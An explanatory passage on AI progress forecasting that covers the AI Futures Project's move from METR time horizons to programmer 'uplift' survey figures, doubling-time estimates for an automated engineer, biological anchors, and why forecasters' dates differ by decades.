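Time horizons became hard to use once METR's tasks became too easy for the best models. In August the AI Futures Project turned to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The forecasters track uplift minus one, which rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling more than three times. They take an uplift of 20 as the sign of an automated engineer. Going from 4 to 20 would take about 13 months if uplift minus one doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo assumes, and about nine if it doubles every 3.5 months. If the staff overestimate uplift, this changes the growth rate only if they exaggerate more than they used to.

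Some forecasters still use biological quantities. According to the AI Futures Project, Epoch AI's economic model GATE derives its training requirement by the same method as Cotra's report. Byrnes also draws on the brain for his guess about a single graphics card, but not for the dates he forecasts.

Forecasters' dates still differ by more than twenty years. Kokotajlo's median for automated software engineering is 2028, Karpathy expects AGI in about 2035, and Byrnes's range for a new kind of AI runs to 2050. Part of the spread comes from forecasting different milestones, since an AI could replace programmers well before it could do every other job. The rest comes mostly from disagreement about whether present methods can reach these milestones, and better estimates of the brain's computation would do little to settle that.
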